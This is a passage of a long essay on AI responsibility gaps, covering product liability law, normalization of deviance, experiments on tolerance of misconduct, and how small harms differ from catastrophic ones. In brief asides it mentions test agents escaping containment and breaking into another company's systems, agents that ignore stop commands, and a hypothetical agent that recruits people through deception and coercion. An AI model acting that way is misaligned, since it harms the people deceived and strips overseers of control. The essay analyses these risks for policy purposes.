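Even without a statute, a court might have rejected the defence that the system acted autonomously, since people who leave a machine running have rarely succeeded in blaming it. The rule may be useful mainly because it settles the question before a company with good lawyers can persuade a sympathetic judge to accept that defence.

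In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, without requiring claimants to prove carelessness. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, which is the ground on which Matthias's elevator company hoped to escape responsibility. The directive also eases the burden of proof for claimants who face excessive difficulty in proving their case because of technical complexity.

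But manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may depart from it. The directive compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, so the business that went bankrupt because an agent kept paying invoices would get nothing.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped in some such cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who have lost only money must therefore rely on the ordinary law of each country. The withdrawal left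 an obvious gap open just as companies were starting to sell agents that handle money, though it did not widen any existing gap.

### Whether anybody was missing

The lawsuits differ from philosophers' examples, which tend to end with no one able to work out who is to blame for an injury. The Key Largo plaintiffs and the families in Arizona and California knew who was driving and who had built the car. Everyone knows which company runs YouTube, and the driverless cars that got no tickets had their operator's name on the door. In each case the obstacle was an immunity, a rule about shared fault or a form with no space for a company, and a legislature could remove any of them.

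The plaintiffs often lacked evidence. Tesla told the Key Largo plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside expert retrieved it. In October 2025, the judge penalised the company for "willful" violations, according to Electrek. The site is openly critical of Tesla, but the sanction was the court's decision. Electrek has also found that Tesla redacts the crash narrative on 99.9 percent of the reports it files with the federal government, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota redact almost none.

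This epistemic gap differs slightly from the one Veluwenkamp described. Investigators easily identified the responsible party but had great difficulty finding out what it had known. Because the punitive damages in Florida depended on what the defendant knew, a company that controls the records can partly control how much blame it faces.

A general agent could make both problems worse. Its developer is likely to hold the most informative logs. Several parties may also be involved, such as the company that trained the model, the company that gave it a payment tool and the customer who wrote the instructions. California's statute reaches all of them, but each can offer evidence that another was more at fault. The Miami jury had only two parties to compare, and assigned 67% of the fault to one and 33% to the other. Dividing fault among four would be harder, but possible. It would be harder still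 to assign fault if the agent's operator used a false name or had copied the model from the internet. Britain's public register prevents this for cars, but agents have no comparable register.

### How long it took

This record could be read as refuting the normalization argument, because these institutions were still able to hold companies responsible. A jury punished Tesla after earlier juries had cleared it, other juries held recommender companies liable despite an immunity that had protected them for decades, and California wrote its rule for agents before most people had used one.

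The verdicts came late, however. The Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still open. The Los Angeles verdict came thirty years after Section 230 became law. By the time of these verdicts, Autopilot and personalised feeds had millions of users, and their makers could afford long appeals and lobbyists. Damages may persuade a company to change a product, but they do not by themselves take it off the market.

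Britain shows that a legislature can act sooner. Its insurance rule predates ordinary use of driverless cars, and a crash there should not leave the victim waiting six years to learn who pays. But the full scheme will not be in place until 2027, while American robotaxis are carrying passengers now. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, a country that holds back driverless cars until its rules are ready loses a real safety benefit in the meantime, though America's lead surely also reflects where the companies are based and how much money they have.

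The record is also biased because it includes only the gaps that someone took to court, and reading more cases would not correct this. A family that accepted a company's explanation or could not find a lawyer leaves no verdict. The cases are therefore good evidence that courts can close a gap, but much weaker evidence of how many gaps stay open. They also cannot show that tolerance of robotaxis or recommenders led anyone to release an agent, because companies did not need a change in liability law to start selling agents.

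When a product does ordinary harm, slow correction is bad but bearable, because there is still time afterwards to compensate some of the injured and make the next product a little safer. A company that updates its general agent every three months would release 25 versions between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and if one of them did catastrophic harm, a judgment six years later would be of little use to anyone. Britain could set its conditions early because the area where a car operates can be marked on a map, and the minister can test the car there before the public rides in it. An agent that works across thousands of websites has no such area, so the temptation to release it first and leave any harm to the courts will be stronger.

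## How people and organisations come to tolerate unanswered harm

Lawsuits record only the harm that someone sued over. Evidence on whether people get used to the rest has to come from studies of how organisations drifted into accidents and experiments on how individuals judge misconduct. This evidence is more limited than the popularity of the phrase "slippery slope" suggests, and one of the best-known experiments has not held up.

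### Drift before a disaster

On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

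In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch Challenger as a case of "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gradually redefines a safety violation as normal because no disaster has followed. Engineers had found and openly documented eroded O-rings after earlier flights, but the erosion looked more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and the burden of proof gradually shifted until, by 1986, engineers had to show that a flight was unsafe, where originally someone had to show that it was safe.

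Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that this explanation does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith, since the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues add the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as further cases, and argue that the four mechanisms behind these disasters also operate at AI developers.

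One cause is production pressure. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modified plane needed software called MCAS to correct its handling. At first MCAS could act only in rare situations, but Boeing expanded its authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers face similar pressure from competitors and from the rivalry between the United States and China, so anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify the delay.

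The second mechanism is false assurance from past success, as with the O-rings. If a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after release, the company may take this as proof that the model and the tests are good. The third, structural secrecy, arises because large organisations divide up their work. Operators at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, without systematic reports, so people who could have acted on the information never received it. At an AI company, a safety team may document a problem but have no power over the release. The fourth is weakened oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw, and AI developers mostly write, run and enforce the safety tests that are supposed to restrain them.

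All this is plausible, but the three cases cannot show how dangerous drift usually is. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say the cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 organisations drift and 3 of the 600 have a disaster. Someone who studied only the three disasters would find drift every time and never see the 597 organisations that drifted without one. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That suggests drift is common, but if it is very common, its presence is a poor predictor of any particular disaster.

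Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence for AI. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both could also happen at companies that were learning from experience. AI developers are also much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness helps much if the organisation's structure stays the same.

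Another difficulty with using *Challenger* to support the normalization argument is that NASA's experience with eroded O-rings made it more tolerant of that same fault. For the normalization argument to hold, tolerance would have to spread much further, from the passengers, jurors and legislators who put up with robotaxi crashes to the companies that build general agents and the officials who might stop them.

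Normalization of deviance also depends on the harm not having happened yet, whereas accepting a responsibility gap means tolerating actual harm, such as a robotaxi injuring a cyclist. The closest equivalent to the shuttle's safe return might be a company facing no lawsuit or suspension after such an injury and learning that these injuries have few consequences for it. This could well happen, but it extends Vaughan's idea beyond what she found at NASA. Her account fits a series of small updates to one product much better, such as updates that raise a payment agent's spending limit.

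Organisations can also stop checking without any history of tolerated harm. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider companies where AI agents write code and a person must approve every change. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 20 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. If the agents submit 200, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she only checks that the automated tests passed before approving it. The records don't show that her review was less thorough. Romanchuk and Bondar say that nobody then has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it. They argue that adding more automated tests makes this worse, because reviewers rely on the results instead of reading the code. They offer no data, which they would need to support their claim that careful review collapses at a threshold instead of declining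 gradually. But if they are roughly right, companies could lose control of their agents because there is too much work to review, even if the public doesn't tolerate unanswered harm from robotaxis.

### Small steps in the laboratory

An earlier experiment shows more concretely than the 2011 study by Corner and colleagues how a category can stretch. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) told students that areas of Finnish countryside qualified for protection if they had an unusually high number of large animal species. Some students learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and others that an area with 218 had. The students then had to classify an area with 179 species. In the first group 11 of 15 said it qualified, and in the second group nobody did.

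Other students rated how convincing they found the argument that protecting the first area would lead to protection for the second. The average rating was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. No Finnish policy actually changed, so the ratings only measure how the argument seemed to the students. The classifications are better evidence that a precedent near a boundary can move it, but the students were applying an unfamiliar category that depended on a single number, and nobody was lobbying them. If people think a general agent is about as different from a robotaxi as an area with 179 species is from one with 218, the robotaxi precedent may not influence them at all.

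The same paper found that people rate slope arguments as stronger when the feared outcome is worse. That makes sense when deciding what to do, but it means the normalization argument will sound fairly strong just because it ends in catastrophe. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) consistently found across 15 studies that conservatives were more receptive than liberals to slope arguments, including everyday ones such as that one cookie today will lead to ten tomorrow. So we can't infer how likely a slide is from how many people fear it.

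A better test would check whether people who watch misconduct grow slowly are more willing to let it pass. Gino and Bazerman (2009) seemed to run such a test in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They showed 76 people pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the amount. Participants earned more for approving higher estimates, but faced a $5 penalty if a random check caught them approving one that was off by more than 10 percent. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. In the last six rounds, both groups saw the same estimates, all about $14. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them, and the other group approved 24 percent.

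This result should no longer count as evidence. Francesca Gino's collaborators use the website Many Co-Authors to report who handled the data in their joint papers. Max Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data for any of them. Ethics Unwrapped's *learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence of fraud in other research by Gino, who denies wrongdoing.

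Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied people's own cheating. *The slippery slope* reports support for a gradual effect across four studies, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of them. In that experiment, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope, unaware that hidden codes would show who had cheated. Some could take $0.25 per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. Others could take $2.50 in every round, or nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 in the last. Students whose rewards rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others. The researchers think this is because people can easily justify a small indiscretion, and then find the next one easier to justify.

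Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite in four studies. In the first, 86 students played the heads of construction companies bidding for a contract. Some could bribe the official who awarded it by inviting him on a private holiday, which guaranteed an advantage in later rounds. Others could start with a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and add the holiday afterwards. Both options cost the same in total. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, students were much more likely to bribe him when they could do it in one step. The researchers suggest that a single large bribe may be easier to rationalise than repeated small ones.

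Both findings may be right, since pocketing a few extra dollars differs from bribing an official. Some people even respond to a lapse by behaving better, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors*. But the normalization argument is mainly about people who tolerate harm done by others. Of these experiments, Bazerman has disowned the one that tested such tolerance most directly.

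### Trust in the car and blame for the crash

Research on self-driving cars is closer to the subject, though it mostly concerns users. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take back control in an emergency. They generally accepted that they were responsible for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over. This suggests that people can gradually stop preparing to carry out a duty they still believe they have. That would be a problem for any company that relies on customers to supervise its agents. The study did not test whether someone who trusts a car also becomes less careful with an agent that pays invoices.

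There is little sign that people have stopped wanting someone to answer for a crash. *Survey Sunday* (Borrás, 2026) reports a poll that asked readers of Electrek, a website about electric cars, who should be responsible when an AI-driven taxi fails. Only 102 of nearly 3,000 votes (about 3.5 percent) were for the person in the driver's seat. Readers chose whether to take part, and Borrás admits to casting at least two of the 102 votes himself, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Electrek's audience thinks. Still, it suggests that this audience would not accept the passenger as a moral crumple zone.

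### When people become stricter

Familiarity with a problem can also make people less tolerant of it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to act as members of an ethics board and decide which of 240 research proposals to approve. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier. In a simpler version, people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call purple ones blue, even when the researchers paid them to be consistent.

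If people judge robotaxis in the same way, safer cars could lead to stricter standards. Once serious crashes become rare, a car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes may start to seem scandalous. The effect also ran the other way when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, and people became less likely to call an ambiguous dot blue. They tested this reverse effect only with dots, but if it holds for harm, people could take each unanswered injury less seriously as the number rises. A growing robotaxi fleet could produce either pattern, because crashes may become rarer per mile while their total number rises.

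Later research has found limits to Levari's effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked people to identify abnormal blood cells and cut the share of abnormal ones from 50 to 20 percent. Participants who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Those without feedback changed little or not at all, and experts responded much as novices did. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found only a weak version of the effect, and only without feedback.

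Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for targets, such as weapons in luggage. People flagged targets less readily when targets were rare, and feedback strengthened this tendency. Regulators also get a kind of feedback from how incident reports turn out. If 98 of 100 reports involve no fault, an official may come to close the next one quickly, even if it describes something new. This could matter more than moral habit for general agents, because an early warning of catastrophe would probably be rare and look much like the false alarms before it.

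A recent decision in California better shows how officials behave. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune (November 2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

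Years of robotaxis on public roads had evidently not made California's officials indifferent to a near miss. This is only one case, and a car that tries to dodge the police is unusually easy to object to. Officials also tightened the rules only for the part of the service that had alarmed them and continued to tolerate the rest. A week later, Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. This selective response is roughly what people who defend accepting some gaps would hope for.

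### Competition and demand

Even if habits of tolerance exist, they may have little to do with why companies release agents. Companies want to get ahead of their competitors, and customers want their travel booked and their email answered. Both motives would exist even if every victim of a robotaxi had received full compensation and an apology.

The rapid spread of personal agents in 2026 supports this explanation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA (October 2026) in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans. It opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune (December 2026)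 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Weeks before the launch, OpenAI had published a report on test agents that escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

The law on vehicles was still unsettled in September 2026, with Tesla's appeal open and Britain's scheme not yet fully in force. Companies that released agents that month therefore could not have been relying on a settled rule that excused the makers of autonomous machines.

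The timing does not rule out habit altogether. Attitudes can change before the law does, and recommender companies, including Meta, had thirty years of immunity in which to get used to not answering for what their software chose. But Meta launched Muse about six months after losing two large verdicts over its products in March 2026. Those verdicts were strong evidence that public tolerance was running out, so competition explains the launch better than habit does.

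Competition and habit can also work together. Barkett and colleagues treat competition as a cause of drift because it creates the pressure that makes shortcuts seem normal. A company might shorten its testing to keep up with a competitor, then keep the shorter schedule because nothing went wrong. This habit comes from the company's own releases, so refusing to accept responsibility gaps for robotaxis would do little to prevent it.

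Public tolerance could affect whether anyone stops a release, but an agent can reach millions of people before legislators have formed any view of it. Habitual tolerance would probably matter more after an agent has done some damage, when officials must decide whether to take it off the market.

These launches also provide little direct evidence about uncontrollable agents. Ten million accounts are evidence of demand, but some of the people who opened them may have used Muse only once, for a minor task such as ordering food. Habit could still matter even if it contributes far less than competition. Its contribution could exceed the earlier break-even figure for human extinction, about 6 in a million, or fall well below it, and experiments on pennies or bribes cannot determine which.

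### What would tell habit from competition

Barkett and colleagues propose a test that uses companies' published safety policies. Researchers would code each revision as stricter or looser and check what had happened shortly before it. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting.

This could distinguish learning from drift, but not habit from competition. A company that knowingly relaxes its rules to keep up with a competitor would leave the same record as one that has stopped noticing the danger. Researchers would need cases in which only one cause changed. Suppose an appeals court throws out a large verdict against a carmaker in a month when no AI company releases anything important. If developers then shorten their testing of agents, or investors and insurers start asking fewer questions about them, that would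 be evidence for the normalization argument. If testing gets shorter only in the weeks after a competitor's launch, competition is the better explanation.

Comparing companies could also help, because Alphabet owns Waymo and builds general models, while OpenAI and Meta run no robotaxis. If experience with unanswered crashes makes a company careless, Alphabet should test its agents less than competitors under similar pressure do. OpenAI and Meta moved quickly without such experience, which is weak evidence against this version of the argument. It isn't evidence against a version in which the whole public gets used to robotaxi harm, since every company would then benefit.

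An experiment on ordinary people would be more useful for testing whether unanswered harm makes the public more tolerant. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read one of two accounts of the same robotaxi crash. In one, the company pays compensation and explains what it has changed. In the other, nobody answers for the crash. All participants would then decide whether a company should be allowed to release an agent that sometimes ignores a stop command. If the normalization argument is right, the second group will be more permissive, while a backlash would make it less so. If competition and demand explain nearly all of the tolerance for such agents, the groups should hardly differ.

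The study would have to be large. If 30 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other would allow the release, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Reading one story is also a poor substitute for ten years of living among robotaxis, so researchers could usefully repeat the question over time in cities with many driverless cars and in similar cities with none.

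If the normalization argument is right and tolerance spreads, strictness should spread too. California's freeway ban should then make the state's residents and officials warier of agents that shop and send email than people in states without such a ban are. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers three weeks after the ban, so it is too soon to tell whether this has happened.

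## Whether small gaps can be separated in principle from catastrophic ones

If tolerance for harm that nobody answers for does spread, people who want to contain it need to set a limit. They might decline to blame anyone when a well-tested robotaxi hits a cyclist, yet insist that nobody release an agent that could wreck a country's power supply. To defend that position, they have to explain how the two cases differ. The harm itself and whether anyone can interrupt it are better grounds for the distinction than the labels "narrow" and "general", which explain it poorly.

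### Two ways to kill 100 people a year

A hypothetical robotaxi fleet kills about 100 people a year, one or two at a time, in unrelated crashes. A hypothetical agent runs a group of chemical plants. Almost every year it kills nobody, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it causes a gas leak that kills 100,000. Both average about 100 deaths a year, so someone who counted only expected deaths would treat them alike.

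A line between small and catastrophic gaps based on the size of the harm has to use the number of people who can die from a single cause instead of a yearly total. The cases differ in that number, while total deaths depend on the period counted. Over a thousand years, Fleet A would also kill about 100,000 people.

Reversibility does not separate the two systems so easily, because no death is reversible. People can, however, reverse the decision to use a system. A city can learn of a problem with Fleet A from one bad year and withdraw its permit when the fleet has done only a small part of the harm it might eventually do. With System B, people would probably get no clear warning before the disaster.

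Money cannot compensate the dead, but it can support their families. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls harm "practically non-compensable" if nobody could bring the lawsuit or collect the judgment. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he applies the term to human extinction, disruption that stops the courts from working, and a disaster that kills a million people. This line is useful to lawyers, but where it falls depends on who has to pay. A start-up with $2 million could not pay a $10 million jury award for one death, yet one death is not a catastrophe in this sense. The line should therefore depend on what the richest party that a court could fairly hold liable can pay.

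Sometimes there is no such party. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize the agent's money. But a ship is usually valuable, whereas an agent that barely covers its server costs may have only a few hundred dollars. If it has caused a few thousand dollars in damage, there is a compensation gap but no catastrophe.

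A better guide is whether failures are independent, and Fleet A and System B could even be the same cars. Take 100,000 cars that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person in a given year. If they fail independently, the fleet kills about 100 people a year, and in 19 years out of 20 the total is between about 80 and 120. Now suppose that all the cars share one flaw, which in any given year either has no effect or makes every car kill someone. Each car still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, but the fleet kills nobody in most years and 100,000 people in the worst.

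Even a slight connection between the cars matters. With *n* cars, a chance *p* for each and a correlation *r* between any two, the standard deviation of the yearly total is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

This comes to about 10 deaths with no correlation and about 316 with a correlation of just 0.01. But correlation is dangerous only when the shared failure is serious. A fault that set every car radio in the fleet to the wrong station on the same morning would not require a new law.

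Predictable rates of harm allowed Simpson and Müller to set a tolerance level for machines whose individual failures nobody can foresee. A regulator can check Fleet A's rate within a year or two, but System B has a 97 percent chance of running for 30 years without killing anyone. A regulator would need about 3,000 years without an accident to be 95 percent confident that System B's yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000. In the meantime, System B would look safer than Fleet A's robotaxis, much as each safe shuttle flight made the eroded O-rings look more acceptable. But predictability is not enough by itself, because a system that reliably killed 100,000 people every year would be far worse than either.

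The remaining candidate for separating small gaps from catastrophic ones is whether somebody can stop the system. If operators can halt the cars after the third unexplained crash, a shared flaw may kill three people instead of 100,000. But stopping a system can be hard. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that a highly automated car needs more reliable parts because no driver can simply deactivate the system when a component fails. Engineers also have to decide what the car should do when it cannot reach a completely safe state.

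These lines work better together than separately. A gap is small if people could interrupt, pay for and learn from the worst harm that a single cause could plausibly do. It is catastrophic if nobody could interrupt that harm in time or repair it afterwards. Size, correlation and the ability to stop mostly determine whether a system's gap is small or catastrophic, while a predictable rate is evidence that it is small. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp ask whether a machine's risk is morally acceptable. The example shows that the machine's average yearly toll cannot settle that question, because Fleet A and System B have the same average.

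### The heap paradox

This boundary is vague. Ten deaths from one cause are not a catastrophe in this sense and ten million are, but nobody can say which death makes the difference. Someone could apply the argument from small differences here too, reasoning that if one more death never turns a small gap into a catastrophic one, a society that accepts the smallest gap has accepted them all.

This objection has the form of an ancient puzzle, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains don't make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the argument works equally well backwards. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being one, so a single grain makes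 a heap too. The same reasoning about deaths would prove both that killing all 8 billion people is a small matter and that one fatal crash is a catastrophe, so it gives us no reason to believe either conclusion.

Most philosophers who study vagueness think the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can discover. Others, called supervaluationists, think a vague word has many acceptable sharp definitions, and that a statement using the word is true if it is true under all of them. On any sensible definition of a catastrophe, human extinction is one and a single crash is not, even if the definitions disagree about 5,000 deaths. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* makes a similar point about weapons. There is probably no precise, non-arbitrary line between those that should be legal and those that should not,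 but hunting rifles and nuclear warheads are clear cases.

As with a speed limit, lawmakers can therefore pick a number in the unclear range, such as 1,000 deaths from one cause. They have some reason to pick a low one, because if they wrongly treat a moderate risk as catastrophic, people lose a useful product for a while, but if they wrongly treat a catastrophic risk as moderate, the harm could be permanent.

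People may still cross the boundary in small steps. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes an everyday version of this problem called the mañana paradox, in which it never matters whether someone does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow. A company that knows its agent sometimes ignores stop commands can use this reasoning to postpone the repair every day until something goes wrong. A fixed deadline helps, even if the exact date is arbitrary, because the engineers no longer have to show that one more day would matter.

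### What a firm has to lose

Fleet A and System B also differ in how much compensation courts can secure for victims. Suppose each belongs to a firm worth $50 billion, and courts award $10 million for every death. Fleet A's firm owes about $1 billion a year, which it can pay if it earns enough from fares. System B's firm owes nothing in most years, but if the disaster happens, it owes $1 trillion and can pay only 5 percent of it. The victims bear the other 95 percent, so there is a compensation gap even if everyone agrees who was to blame.

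Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how it affects behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. In his model, a firm takes precautions that cost *x*, and an accident that does harm *L* then happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as the firm takes more care. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

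*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

A firm that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, will instead minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

The firm takes too little care because it leaves part of the harm out of its calculation. Suppose either firm could halve its risk by spending $200 million a year.

| | Fleet A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
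| Average damages the firm pays per year | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Harm avoided by halving the risk | $500 million | $500 million |
| Damages the firm avoids by halving the risk | $500 million | $25 million |

The precaution would save as many lives on average with System B as with Fleet A, but only Fleet A's firm would take it, because that firm would save more money than it spends.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays no matter how careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. Suppose the precaution cost $40 million instead of $200 million and courts regarded it as proper care. System B's firm would still refuse the precaution under strict liability, because the firm would save only $25 million, but would take it under negligence, because the firm would save the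 whole $50 million. At $200 million, the firm would refuse under either rule.

But a careful firm pays nothing under negligence for the risk that remains, so it has little financial reason to ask whether it should run the system at all. Even strict liability may not give it enough reason. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. According to an essay in Noema, once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, further harm makes no difference to its finances. System B's firm has the same $50 billion at stake whether its agent kills 100,000 people or 10 million.

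Real executives presumably do not want to kill anyone, and they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, so they have more reason for caution than the model implies. However, Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces add to the effect of liability for small risks and for accidents involving a firm's products, but provide too little discipline for other catastrophic accidents. Passengers can avoid a taxi company that keeps crashing, but people who live near a chemical plant are often not its customers, and nothing has happened yet to alarm them. Trout has a commercial interest, as someone who recommends an insurance mandate and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but this part of the argument does not depend on that interest.

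Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that lawsuits can still deter catastrophes if courts punish near misses. He imagines an agent that uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 people for a risky drug trial, in which each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the agent carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would let each participant collect $20 million in punitive damages, so that the companies responsible pay for the catastrophe they risked. The damages would total $2 billion, which a firm worth $50 billion can afford.

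This would work if dangerous systems usually did some smaller harm first. Weil concedes that it works badly when such warnings are unlikely, and System B gives none, since it kills either nobody or 100,000 people. If only one in ten dangerous releases led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. The original award is already 200 times the compensation, and the attorneys general in the Tesla appeal want a limit of three times. Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty and must estimate earlier, with less information. That is a fair defence of juries, but it doesn't help when there is no near miss for a jury to consider.

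*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines two remedies that apply before anyone gets hurt. For catastrophes, this timing matters more than the choice of remedy, because a judgment afterwards cannot compensate for the harm or lead the firm to do better next time.

### Responsibility for survival

In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) thought that technology required forward-looking responsibility. He argued that earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries, and that nobody held people responsible for the distant, unintended effects of a well-considered act. But the effects of modern technology spread across the world, build on one another and cannot always be reversed. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of human action be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

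Jonas contrasted his imperative with Immanuel Kant's test, which asks whether a person can consistently will that everyone follow the same rule. Jonas saw no contradiction in wanting a good life now even if humanity ends later, so he thought Kant's test could not forbid it. He addressed his imperative to public policy, since a private person's choices rarely have effects on that scale.

Looking forward is necessary because complaints may come too late or never. Jonas observed that future people have no lobby, and that by the time they can complain, the culprits will be gone. If humanity becomes extinct, no one will be left to complain, blame anyone or receive payment, so the culpability and compensation gaps will hardly matter. The obligation gap is the important one, and people can close it only in advance.

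Jonas also treats ignorance differently from Matthias, who thinks it excuses the manufacturer. Jonas thinks that when people's power to act exceeds their ability to foresee the consequences, their ignorance is a reason for restraint. On this view, an engineer who cannot predict what a powerful agent will do has a reason not to release it.

Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, explains that Jonas modelled responsibility on a parent's duty to a newborn, which does not depend on getting anything in return. Chernilo objects that Jonas favours the future over the present and leaves unclear how much people alive today should give up. Jonas also had more faith in technocrats than in democratic debate. The first objection applies to robotaxis, because delaying them for the sake of future generations could lead to deaths this year that safer cars would have prevented.

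Jonas's imperative does not forbid System B, because humanity would survive the loss of 100,000 people. A wide range of disasters would cause more harm than a firm can pay for without ending humanity. Lawsuits cannot adequately deter these disasters, and the imperative does not forbid them. A rule against System B needs a lower threshold than extinction, such as harm that nobody could interrupt or repair.

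*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that AI governance concentrates too much on prevention. It argues that lawyers should pay more attention to who compensates victims, because AI systems adapt and behave unexpectedly once people use them. This is good advice for Fleet A, whose operator will have another year to apply the lesson, but the same unpredictability is a reason not to switch on System B.

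### Hard cases

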